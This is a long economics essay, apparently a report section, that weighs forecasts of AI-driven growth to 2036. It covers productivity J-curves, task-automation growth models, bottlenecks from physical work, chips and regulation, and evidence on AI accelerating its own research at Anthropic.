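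A firm whose 100 workers make 100 units might move five of them to redesigning the work around agents. Output falls to 95 units and measured productivity drops by 5%, although the five are producing something valuable. Two years later the redesign is finished, and all 100 workers return to ordinary work and make 115 units. Measured productivity has risen by 21% from its low point, while the true gain since the start is 15%. The statistics understate progress at first and overstate it later, which gives the curve its J shape.

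American factories showed a similar pattern with the AI they used before large language models. Using Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that plants that used more AI were less productive at first, but that the early adopters that survived grew faster later. Younger plants did better than older ones, and about half of the loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the dip was mostly a real loss of output while firms adjusted, not a measurement error. There is also some evidence for the hidden asset. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains from AI to "organization capital", the lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm that its workers acquire on the job.

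The J-curve can easily become an excuse, since poor productivity figures fit both a technology that will pay off later and one that never will. But the amount of growth it can conceal is limited, because unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while its share of the economy is rising. To conceal an extra five percentage points of growth a year for three years, firms would have to move about 15% of all their work into reorganisation, which would be obvious. Concealing half a point a year for four years would require moving only 2%. The J-curve could therefore plausibly conceal an effect as large as the computer boom's, but not a transformation that has already begun.

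### Will agents spread faster than electric motors?

The usual precedent is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from them to the machines. Owners had to place the machines where a shaft could reach them, usually in buildings of several storeys. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else, which gained them little. The big improvement came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

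Electrification took about forty years to produce a surge in productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factory power in 1899. Productivity surged only in the 1920s, when electric motors supplied a little over half. Much of the delay was rational, because an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had no reason to tear it down.

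Firms can adopt agents without waiting for old equipment to wear out, because most offices already have the computers and connections they need. A trial costs very little, and 73% of the AI users in Goldman's survey spent nothing or less than $100 a month. Switching is easy too. When Fable 5 disappeared, its share of its users' pull requests fell from 82% to under 1% almost at once, whereas a factory could not have replaced its motors in a day. Use also spreads between colleagues. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying the new command-line agent were about three times as high if more than a quarter of nearby colleagues were using it than if none were.

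Other obstacles are as slow to overcome as ever. Agents helped much less with older code at He and colleagues' company, and banks, hospitals and governments run on even older systems. Nearly half of the small-business workers in the MH&L News report named privacy or security as a barrier, and an agent without access to private records can't do much of the work that depends on them. Someone also has to answer for an agent's mistakes, which can be harder to notice than a broken motor because a wrong answer can look finished.

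Catalini and colleagues base a theory on this last difference. In their model, the cost of doing a task by machine keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time and experience, so checking becomes the limit on growth and firms are tempted to deploy unchecked work. The theory fits the rise in unreviewed code quite well, but it assumes that AI is poor at checking AI's work, since the two can miss the same errors. If AI reviewers become dependable, checking will limit growth less. The company studied by He and colleagues already relies heavily on AI reviewers, and so far the share of changes it has had to reverse hasn't risen.

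Forty years therefore looks like too long a lag for agents. Under very good conditions, one software company doubled its count of merged changes in ten months, but older factories that adopted industrial AI struggled for years. A reasonable guess is a lag of a few years for young and software-heavy firms and a decade or more for most others. ChatGPT will be 14 years old at the end of 2036, so much of the effect could arrive by then. But if agents only repeat electrification at a faster pace, growth would be like that of the 1920s or the 1990s. Growth of 10% a year would require agents to do something electricity never did, such as take over nearly all of people's work or speed up invention itself.

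### What growth would settle the matter

Hours worked in American business are barely rising, so for output to grow by 10% a year in 2036, output per hour would have to grow almost as fast. The table sets out three simple paths for yearly productivity growth, starting from today's 2.1%. In the first, growth rises to 3% and stays there, about what one would expect from a second computer boom. In the second, it climbs steadily from 2030 to reach 10% in 2036. In the third, it starts rising later and doubles every two years.

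| Path | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Transformation, steady climb | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Transformation, late surge | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

Until about 2030, the national figures can't show which of these paths the economy is on, and slow diffusion may even look better for a while. Growth above 4% for two full years in a row, outside a recovery from recession, would be hard to explain as ordinary diffusion. If growth is still near 3% in 2034, a gradual transformation by 2036 is almost ruled out. Only a very abrupt one would remain possible, of the kind the AI Futures Project expects from automated research.

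Any effect on productivity should appear in industry figures before national ones. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy could raise its output per hour by 20% a year and still add only one percentage point to national productivity growth. Gallup finds daily use of AI highest in technology, at 44% of employees, and finance, at 29%, so productivity growth should speed up there first.

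## How much growth follows when agents do part of the work

A fast-growing industry adds to national growth only in proportion to its size, and the same is true of a task. This rule is called Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who proved it in the 1970s. It implies that AI raises total factor productivity by roughly the share of the economy's costs that it affects, multiplied by the average saving on those costs. If customer support made up 2% of all costs and agents halved its cost, there would be a one-time productivity gain of about 1%. The rule works well for small changes, but a transformation would require large ones, and the tasks that agents can't do would then matter more than those they can.

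### Acemoglu's estimate with newer numbers

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used the theorem to reach his very low forecast. He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of work and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work. In early trials, AI had cut labour costs by about 27%. Since labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks, their total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

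Each of his three main inputs now looks low. The table changes them one at a time and then together.

| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | Newer value | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Work that AI can help with | 20% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Share of that work where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 45% | 1.1% |
| All three | | | 6.0% |
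| All three, but agents save 90% of labour cost | | | 12% |

The first new value, the share of tasks exposed, is a rough midpoint. Wan and colleagues found that chatbots could speed up at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. If every occupation counts equally, between 23% and 73% of all tasks are exposed. The 50% for use is a guess about 2036, since AI still has little recorded use in most exposed tasks. The 45% comes from Merali's trial, in which people with AI earned 81% more per minute, so they took 45% less time. That is generous compared with Microsoft, where engineers merged 24% more changes each, equivalent to about 19% less time per change.

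A gain of 6% over ten years is about 0.6 percentage points a year, as much as the computer boom of the 1990s added. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 points a year, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Output would rise by more than productivity, because firms invest more when investment pays better. If capital receives 40% of income, a 6% productivity gain eventually raises output by about 10%.

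The share of work affected matters most. It could in principle rise more than twentyfold, from 4.6% to nearly 100%, while the cost saving can rise at most sevenfold. Newer evidence has also raised the estimate of the share more, from 4.6% to 25%, compared with an increase from 14.4% to 24% for the saving. A forecaster who wants to improve on Acemoglu's number should therefore spend most of the effort on estimating how much work agents will take on, and much less on how many minutes they save on each task.

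No value in the table comes close to a transformation, but Hulten's theorem couldn't reliably predict one anyway. It treats each task's share of spending as fixed, and a large fall in cost can change that share. Suppose firms spend 10% of their budgets on drafting documents, and the cost of drafting halves repeatedly. If they need hardly any more documents than before, drafting takes just over 5% of their spending after one halving and less than 3% after two, so each further halving saves them less. But if they keep finding new uses for cheap documents, the share stays the same or grows, and later halvings are worth at least as much as the first.

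So far, computing has been more like the first case. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites the Stanford economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% a year over the same period.

### What bottlenecks do to output

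Jones explains the computing puzzle with "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else because the economy can't do without them. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients, wait for reviews and get a date in court.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amount of each task done. The usual one has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts *X*₁ and *X*₂, it is

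*Y* = (½*X*₁^ρ + ½*X*₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both tasks start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The table shows how output changes if AI multiplies the amount of the first task that gets done while the amount of the second stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output if the first task rises a hundredfold | Output if it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
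| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the two tasks are complements, and the task that AI doesn't do limits output. Above one, they are substitutes, so the economy can keep growing by doing more of the task that has become cheap. At one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *Y* = *X*₁^½ × *X*₂^½, which Robert Solow used for capital and labour in his original growth model, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains. Output has no upper limit in that case either, but each doubling of the first task raises it by only 41%.

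Most of the evidence points to an elasticity below one. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 and cite a study that estimated 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. These estimates describe economies in which firms had little reason to reduce their dependence on human work. Over ten years, firms might find ways to do so. For instance, a law firm that can't get more court dates could take more disputes to arbitration. Such changes would raise the elasticity, though probably not above one for the economy as a whole.

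Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. They also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they estimate is a third of the economy. Unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for agents.

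### If agents do part of the work for free

The gain from free cognitive work is small partly because that calculation assumes the accountants and programmers whose work disappears don't do anything else. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead spread all workers over the tasks that machines can't yet do, which makes the gain much larger.

The simplest version has fixed proportions, so σ is zero and every product needs each task in a set amount. Take an economy with 100 workers, each doing one of 100 equally large tasks. Agents take over 50 of the tasks at no cost. The 50 displaced workers join the other 50 on the remaining tasks, which now have two people each. Those tasks get done twice as often, agents easily keep up with the rest, and output doubles. In general, if agents do a share *s* of all labour, output rises at most by a factor of

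1/(1 − *s*)

The table spreads that gain evenly over ten years. The last two columns relax the assumptions about capital and about workers.

| Share of labour automated | Output multiplied by | Growth per year | If capital doesn't grow | If only half the displaced workers find new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 15% | 19% |

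The main growth column assumes that buildings, vehicles and machines expand as fast as output. If they don't expand at all, and capital receives 40% of income, growth falls by almost half. The column also assumes that every displaced worker retrains at once and does the new job as well as the people already in it. If no displaced workers changed jobs, agents would make goods cheaper to produce, but output wouldn't rise in this version, because each remaining task would have the same number of people as before.

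The same formula gives a rough target for transformation. Growth of 10% a year for ten years multiplies output by 2.6, so machines would have to take over about 61% of all labour by the end of 2036. If other progress added its usual 2% a year, 53% would be enough. Jones and Tonetti count about half of labour as cognitive, so agents that work only through computers would have to take over nearly all of it, and almost everyone who did that work would need a hands-on job.

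Combining the two approaches explains much of the disagreement. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, free cognitive work adds less than a fifth to output, or about 1.8% a year over a decade. With the same agents and bottlenecks, output rises 48%, or 4% a year, if all the displaced workers move into hands-on jobs and do them well. If capital doubles too, output rises 138%, or 9% a year.

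Late automation also raises output much more than early automation. Increasing the automated share of labour from 20% to 30% raises output by 14%, while increasing it from 80% to 90% doubles output. Modest growth in the first years would therefore be weak evidence about later growth. But a forecaster who relies on the later gains has to believe that agents and robots will quickly automate the last and hardest tasks.

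Catalini and colleagues think human checking will be the task that remains. If checking takes a fifth of the time the work used to take, output could still rise fivefold, or 17% a year over ten years. Checking would prevent transformation only if it took about 40% as long as the work used to take, or if agents could do much less of the work.

### Why the growth models disagree

Most economists who model AI treat tasks as complements. They disagree about whether machines will ever do every essential task and, more importantly for a forecast to 2036, how soon.

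Aghion and colleagues show how near-complete automation can still produce ordinary growth. In their example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks done by machines approaches 100%, but machine-made goods also become cheap, so people spend a smaller part of their income on each of them. These two effects roughly cancel, so growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income stays near a third. Similarly, over the past century, farming and then manufacturing became far more productive and shrank as shares of the economy.

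If machines can do everything, labour no longer limits output, and the economy grows by building more machines. Growth is roughly the share of output that people invest, times the yearly output of each dollar of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. With Jones and Tonetti's starting values (people invest 20% of output, a dollar of capital yields 40 cents a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year), growth is only 3% a year. If a dollar of capital yielded a dollar a year instead, growth would be 15%. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap for what they produce or keep getting better.

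Jones and Tonetti list Philip Trammell, Anton Korinek, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among the economists who see explosive growth as possible when AI automates both production and research. The argument depends on increasing returns. Twice as many workers with twice as much capital produce twice as much. If the extra researchers among them also make everyone 20% more productive, output rises 2.4 times, and the next doubling comes sooner. A population of AI workers could grow in proportion to output, which human populations can't do. The *AI and jobs* review also cites Trammell and Korinek for the result that labour's share of income collapses only if AI can eventually do all jobs.

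Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar long-run result without assuming that machines replace everyone. He calls a task "bottleneck work" if growth can't continue without it and "supplementary" if it can. In his model, machines can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and they eventually do all the bottleneck work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. According to Fortune's summary (2026), he thinks most work isn't important enough to be worth automating.

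*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, includes investment in chips as well as the automation of tasks. An imaginary planner decides each year how much to spend on chips, AI research, other capital and consumption. Every tenfold rise in effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) automates the same additional share of tasks. If full automation were five such steps away, each step would automate a fifth of the tasks that people do now. The tasks are always complements, and users can choose whether displaced workers all move to other tasks or all leave the workforce.

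GATE could overestimate growth because its planner invests more sensibly than competing firms would, and because its main version treats manual work the same as office work. But it also leaves out any effect of AI on the rest of science and technology, which the researchers acknowledge may make their estimates much too conservative.

Each of these models can produce modest or very fast growth, depending on one or two assumptions.

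| Model | Growth stays modest if | Growth becomes very fast if |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Some essential tasks always need people | Machines do every task, or σ is high enough |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines improve as they have across business as a whole | Machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have |
| Restrepo | Computing power stops growing | Computing power keeps growing quickly |
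| Trammell and Korinek | AI can't do some jobs | AI can do every job |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can't broadly replace workers | People can build AI workers from output, and more workers bring more ideas |
| *GATE* | Chips are slow to expand and displaced workers don't move | Computing power reaches the level needed for full automation |

Only Jones and Tonetti tie their forecast closely to history. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Most growth came from moving more tasks to machines. They calculate that American business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth if it had stopped automating new tasks in 1950.

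When machines keep improving at the average historical rate, growth in the simulation reaches only 2.5% by 2075. When machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Growth in 2036 would be about 8%, just below the lowest rate that counts as transformation. Unless some tasks always need people, income in this second case becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes anything real.

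This exercise is useful, but its historical data are less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated since 1950, and they call this measurement "heroic". When they halved the rate of automation it reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it can't literally describe today's economy.

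McCluskey, the forecaster who expected growth of 32% a year, criticises a later version of the paper in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Growth in the paper's fastest case reaches 13% by 2040, but he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the wider disagreement largely to the weight that economists put on weak links. That is partly right, but McCluskey objects mostly to the paper's slow pace of automation. He could accept an elasticity of 0.3 and still expect explosive growth if machines took over the weak links within fifteen years.

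A forecast to 2036 also depends more on how fast automation advances than on whether machines eventually do every task, which is mostly irrelevant over ten years. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates 3% of tasks look the same for 75 years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

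History gives some support to the view that machines will take over the weak links slowly, because earlier machines needed people to direct them. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Agents can choose some of the steps themselves, and as they get better at this, earlier computers become a less useful guide to their effects.

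### Physical work

Half of all labour is hands-on, so in the fixed-proportions calculation agents without bodies can at most double output, a one-time gain. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as calming a confused elderly patient with dementia overnight or rewiring a renovated building. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that a single essential physical task that machines can never do would keep human labour necessary, even with unlimited computing power.

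A single task that still needed people would not prevent rapid growth, though. If it needed 5% of today's labour, output could rise twentyfold before the task took up the whole workforce. Growth by 2036 will depend on how much physical work robots can take over, and robots are still well behind agents, both in homes and on the roads.

Even a good general-purpose robot would take time to build in large numbers. Suppose factories made one million of them in 2028 and doubled production every year. By the end of 2036 they would have made about 510 million, one for every seven workers in the world. Production that year would be nearly three times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. A robot that worked day and night might do the work of three or four people, so this many could make a transformation possible. But each year of delay at the start would halve the total. Doubling every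 year for eight years is also much faster than the growth of well over 20% that McCluskey thinks manufacturing can often manage.

People may also do physical work better with an agent's help. An electrician's apprentice with a camera and an earpiece could perhaps handle jobs that now need someone with ten years' experience. This would make it easier for displaced office workers to move into physical work, which matters a lot in the calculations above. But the agent couldn't do any of the manual work itself, and until robots improve a great deal, physical work looks like the most serious limit on growth before 2036.

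### Chips and power for running agents

Every copy of an agent needs chips and electricity to run, even though copying the software is free. If an agent running continuously needs one kilowatt for its chips and their cooling, a hundred million agents would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. If each chip could serve ten agents at once, 10 gigawatts would be enough. Real agents vary greatly in how much computing they need, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

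Cost is less of an obstacle than quantity. If a gigawatt of data centre costs $40 billion, the hardware in the first case costs $40,000 per agent, less than an American office worker costs in a year. An agent that did one worker's job would pay for its hardware within about a year, giving investors a strong reason to build more.

They can't build arbitrarily fast, however. In *GATE*, expanding a stock of ordinary capital *K* by an amount *I* costs

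*I* + *aI*²/(2*K*)

where *a*, measured in years, sets how quickly haste becomes expensive. If *a* is two years, a 10% expansion within a year costs a tenth more than its normal price, and doubling the stock within a year costs twice the normal price. The researchers put a similar penalty on chips and let users add limits from energy and waste heat. High prices also encourage firms to find ways around a shortage, for example by using smaller models for easy tasks. Chips and power will therefore probably delay growth by a few years and not prevent it, unless agents turn out to need far more computing for each hour of useful work than this example assumes.

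### Rules and the demand for people

Governments can reserve work for people by requiring a licence, a signature or a trial. Under the fixed-proportions formula, output could still rise fivefold if rules reserved 20% of all labour for people. If they reserved 40%, the limit would be 2.5 times, or 9.6% a year over the decade. Rules for medicine, law and aviation alone wouldn't cover that much labour, but they could limit growth more than their share of labour suggests if other industries depend on the approvals.

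Countries that restrict agents would also see others grow faster, which might persuade them to relax their rules. But voters who lose jobs could just as easily demand stricter ones, and a government could slow agents everywhere at once by taxing chips or limiting large training runs. Regulation is therefore the hardest limit to forecast. It could delay a transformation well beyond 2036 if enough large countries wanted that.

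People also want some services to be provided by humans, however capable machines become. Few parents would send a five-year-old to a kindergarten without human teachers, and professional sport without human athletes would be a different product. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, these services are weak links like any others. Restrepo would call many of them supplementary, because the rest of the economy can grow without them.

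Both can be right because they describe different things. A shortage of kindergarten teachers doesn't stop anyone from building robots or power stations. But as manufactured goods become cheap, families may spend a growing share of their income on teachers, carers and live performers, whose output per hour hardly rises. Measured growth then slows towards the growth rate of those services. William Baumol described this effect, known as the cost disease, in 1967. It takes time to develop because these services must first become a large part of spending, so over ten years it is more likely to trim fast growth than to prevent it.

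### What GDP misses

Statisticians estimate real growth by weighting each good's growth by its share of spending. A good that makes up 5% of spending and doubles in quantity in a year adds five percentage points to that year's growth. If its price falls so far that it makes up only 1% of spending, the same doubling adds one point. The smaller weight is partly justified, because buyers who already have plenty of a good don't value another unit of it much.

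Some gains, however, don't appear in output figures. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) points out that a digital good can be very useful even if its price is close to zero. If a million people who each used to pay a lawyer $100 for advice get equally good advice free from an agent, $100 million of spending disappears. Unless statisticians treat the two as the same service and record a fall in its price, output appears to shrink even though only the lawyers are worse off.

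AI could therefore improve people's lives a good deal more than growth figures reflect. This doesn't support forecasts of 10% or 30% growth, because those are forecasts of the figures themselves. But people who believe in a large change that growth figures miss can look for it in official statistics that don't depend on prices, such as death rates and working hours. Free medical advice that saved many lives would lower death rates, and free services that replaced a lot of paid work would let people work shorter hours for the same standard of living.

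## Whether AI progress can continue and speed itself up

For the economy to grow by 10% a year until 2036, machines would have to take over more than half of all labour. Today's agents can't do that, so such growth depends largely on how fast they improve. Until recently, people drove nearly all the improvement by building bigger computers and coming up with better ideas. Agents now help build their successors, and METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It is less clear whether that pace can last once chips and money run short, or whether it will rise further.

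### What has made the models better

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power, finding better methods, gathering better data, or letting it practise on tasks and rewarding success, which is called reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes how a company builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to bring out abilities that pretraining left latent.

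It is easiest to see how much better methods contribute when computing power is fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, everyone uses the same eight chips and has to reach the same accuracy, so all of the fall in training time came from better methods. METR (2026) found that most of the early gains came from methods already developed elsewhere, while later gains more often came from new ones.

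The main source of progress has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again.

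This history suggests that progress can continue even if one method runs out. But faster progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up AI research, since people invented reasoning models without much help from AI.

### How long computing power can keep growing

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. It thought the supply of chips, electricity and data would allow a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. At fourfold a year, the largest run would reach that size in late 2029, so the trend could continue for about three more years before reaching these limits. Electricity was the tightest limit. In a later report with EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, Epoch AI expected the largest run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, or about as much as 4 to 16 large nuclear reactors supply.

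Cost limits this growth at around the same time. If a dollar buys a third more computing each year, quadrupling a run's computing annually triples its cost. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost $81 billion in four years, $729 billion in six and $59 trillion in ten, about half of the world's current annual output. Fourfold annual growth can't last until 2036, and will probably end in the early 2030s at the latest.

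Revenue has so far grown fast enough to make investors willing to pay. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025. Two years of eightfold growth would raise that to $1.9 trillion a year, so this rate can't last either, but even a few hundred billion a year would pay for several more rounds of larger models.

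If computing power grew more slowly, AI progress would slow but not stop. Suppose half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power then doubled a third as often and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at two-thirds of its old pace. Methods would have to improve 1.7 times as fast to make up the loss. Whether they can depends on how much research AI systems do and how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

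### An equation for research feedback

METR uses a simple equation for this that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *R* × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the quality of the methods, for example how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. *R* is research effort, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as methods improve. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the rate of progress for a team of the same size, so the company has to double the team to keep up the old pace. If β is zero, ideas don't get harder to find.

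Now let AI systems do all the research, and suppose that better methods make them proportionally more productive as researchers. *R* then rises in step with *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(1 − β)

If β is below 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If β is above 1, the extra effort doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty, and progress slows. Forecasters often use 1/β instead, called returns to effort, which is the number of times *A* doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Growth accelerates when returns exceed 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of *A* takes if the first takes a year.

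| β | Returns to effort | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |

If β is 1.5, just under five doublings occur in ten years, compared with ten at a steady pace. If β is 0.5, the doublings become infinitely fast after about three and a half years. That can't happen, so some limit outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow the doublings before then.

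The speedrun gives some direct evidence on β that is surprisingly favourable to acceleration. Making a run 1% faster took people about as many hours of work when runs lasted one and a half minutes as when they lasted three, which implies a β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Its time estimates rely on interviews with two contestants and an AI model's guesses from the code, and they omit the work behind ideas that contestants borrowed. In later work at the research group Forethought, Davidson guessed that returns for AI software as a whole are about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range, so the equation can't yet be used to predict whether progress will speed up.

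AI can also speed up research considerably without any self-sustaining feedback. If agents triple the effective effort of a human team, the growth rate triples at once, whatever β is. When β is above zero, growth then slows again unless effort keeps rising. METR (2026) objected in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that the company had overlooked the possibility of large acceleration well before full automation.

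### Whether experiments need too many chips

AI research requires chips to run experiments as well as researchers to think. Erdil and Barnett object to the AI Futures Project that if a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers would be left waiting for their experiments to finish.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025 from data on four AI companies and got two incompatible answers. When they measured the computing power available for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means extra labour could easily replace computing power. When they measured how many experiments a company could run on models as large as the best current ones, it was about zero. If labour and computing power start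 out equally important, a hundredfold increase in AI research labour would raise research effort about 35-fold in the first case and not at all in the second.

The main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. But a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and tests near full size need more computing power with every generation. The speedrun is somewhat encouraging. One contestant used its tiny models to invent the Muon optimizer, a technique for adjusting a model's weights during training, and other developers have since adopted it widely. One of the two contestants METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their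 successful entries, though a full run in this contest takes less than two minutes.

Chips seem scarcer at the leading companies. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chip capacity it gave to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity almost immediately. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were limiting them. OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

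METR's finding of no significant bottleneck at Anthropic covers only the next 12 months, and Anthropic redacted the details. The stock of chips is still growing fast but may grow much more slowly after about 2030. If better methods are a poor substitute for more chips, AI's feedback into its own research will be strongest in the next few years and weaken afterwards. If they are a good substitute, they could make up for the slowdown in chip growth.

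### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the closest look any outside group has had at research feedback. METR analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing use and the efficiency of methods, staff surveys and records of code, and interviewed about 15 key employees. In exchange, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version of the roughly 100-page report.

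The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the year since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a doubling, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, also draws on the interviews and the redacted material.

The unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the newer internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. Someone could reach that view by looking only at released models.

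METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it attributes a majority of the current speed-up to AI. AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one if its share were 80%, or nearer 1.5 times if its share were just over half. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The gain also came mostly from AI helping people, and AI made few contributions entirely by itself. The all-AI version of the equation therefore doesn't yet describe Anthropic, but *R* has risen a good deal.

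There are reasons to trust the finding despite the redactions. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to models. By Mowshowitz's account, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the finding didn't simply confirm their expectations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of the conclusions but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying the details would help competitors go faster.

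That is a respectable reason, but outsiders still can't check the most important evidence. One year is also a short time over which to measure a change of pace. And if a company trains its models hard on the kinds of task in its own index, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness. The doubling is probably real for well-specified tasks, but nobody has shown it for other tasks.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

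Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model report that they are, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gathered these answers from interviews and informal Slack polls. The answers seem hard to reconcile with progress that has only doubled.

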